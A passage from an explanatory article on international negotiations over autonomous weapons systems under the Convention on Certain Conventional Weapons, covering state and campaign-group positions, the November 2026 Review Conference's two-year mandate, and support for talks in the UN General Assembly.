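Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, did not want the report to imply that it had accepted the protocol's rules as customary law. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument and ruled out any duty to share source code or training data. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. China said it supported the continuous development of rules within the convention.

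By early September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, or 55% of its 128 parties. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument, but was open to combining binding rules with political commitments. France could accept negotiations but offered to work on any mandate that might win consensus.

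The ICRC considered even the July draft incomplete, because it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people or restrict targets to military objectives by nature, but strong enough to begin negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, told Reuters that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

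Governments disagree partly about whether existing law is clear enough. Russia is right that the law already applies to AWS, but governments differ on when an autonomous attack begins, whether someone must remain able to stop it and whether the law requires human judgement at all. If they rely on existing law alone, each government will answer those questions for its own weapons. A treaty could settle them, though one that needed everyone's consent might repeat the disagreement in vaguer words. According to a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the September report does little more than restate existing IHL.

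### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, a meeting held every five years. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

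The conference ended early on 21 November without such a mandate. The conference president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" and the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument. It will also recommend the instrument's legal status, and Anews reports that a binding protocol is one option.

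This goes further than the previous mandate, under which the group only had to formulate elements. It is closer to the longer, more technical process the United States requested than to the one-year negotiation campaigners wanted. It also postpones the main dispute, because the governments that rejected the word "negotiate" in 2026 can still refuse a binding protocol in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Van Rooijen's concern about delay is reasonable, because armed forces may spend those two years buying weapons they will later be reluctant to give up.

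Treaty supporters have much broader backing outside the CCW. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly can decide by majority vote, and states have previously negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. Russia says that moving the talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. South Africa, which wants binding rules, also warned against moving them because separate processes could deepen divisions between states. A treaty made without the United States and Russia could set a clear standard for human control, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.
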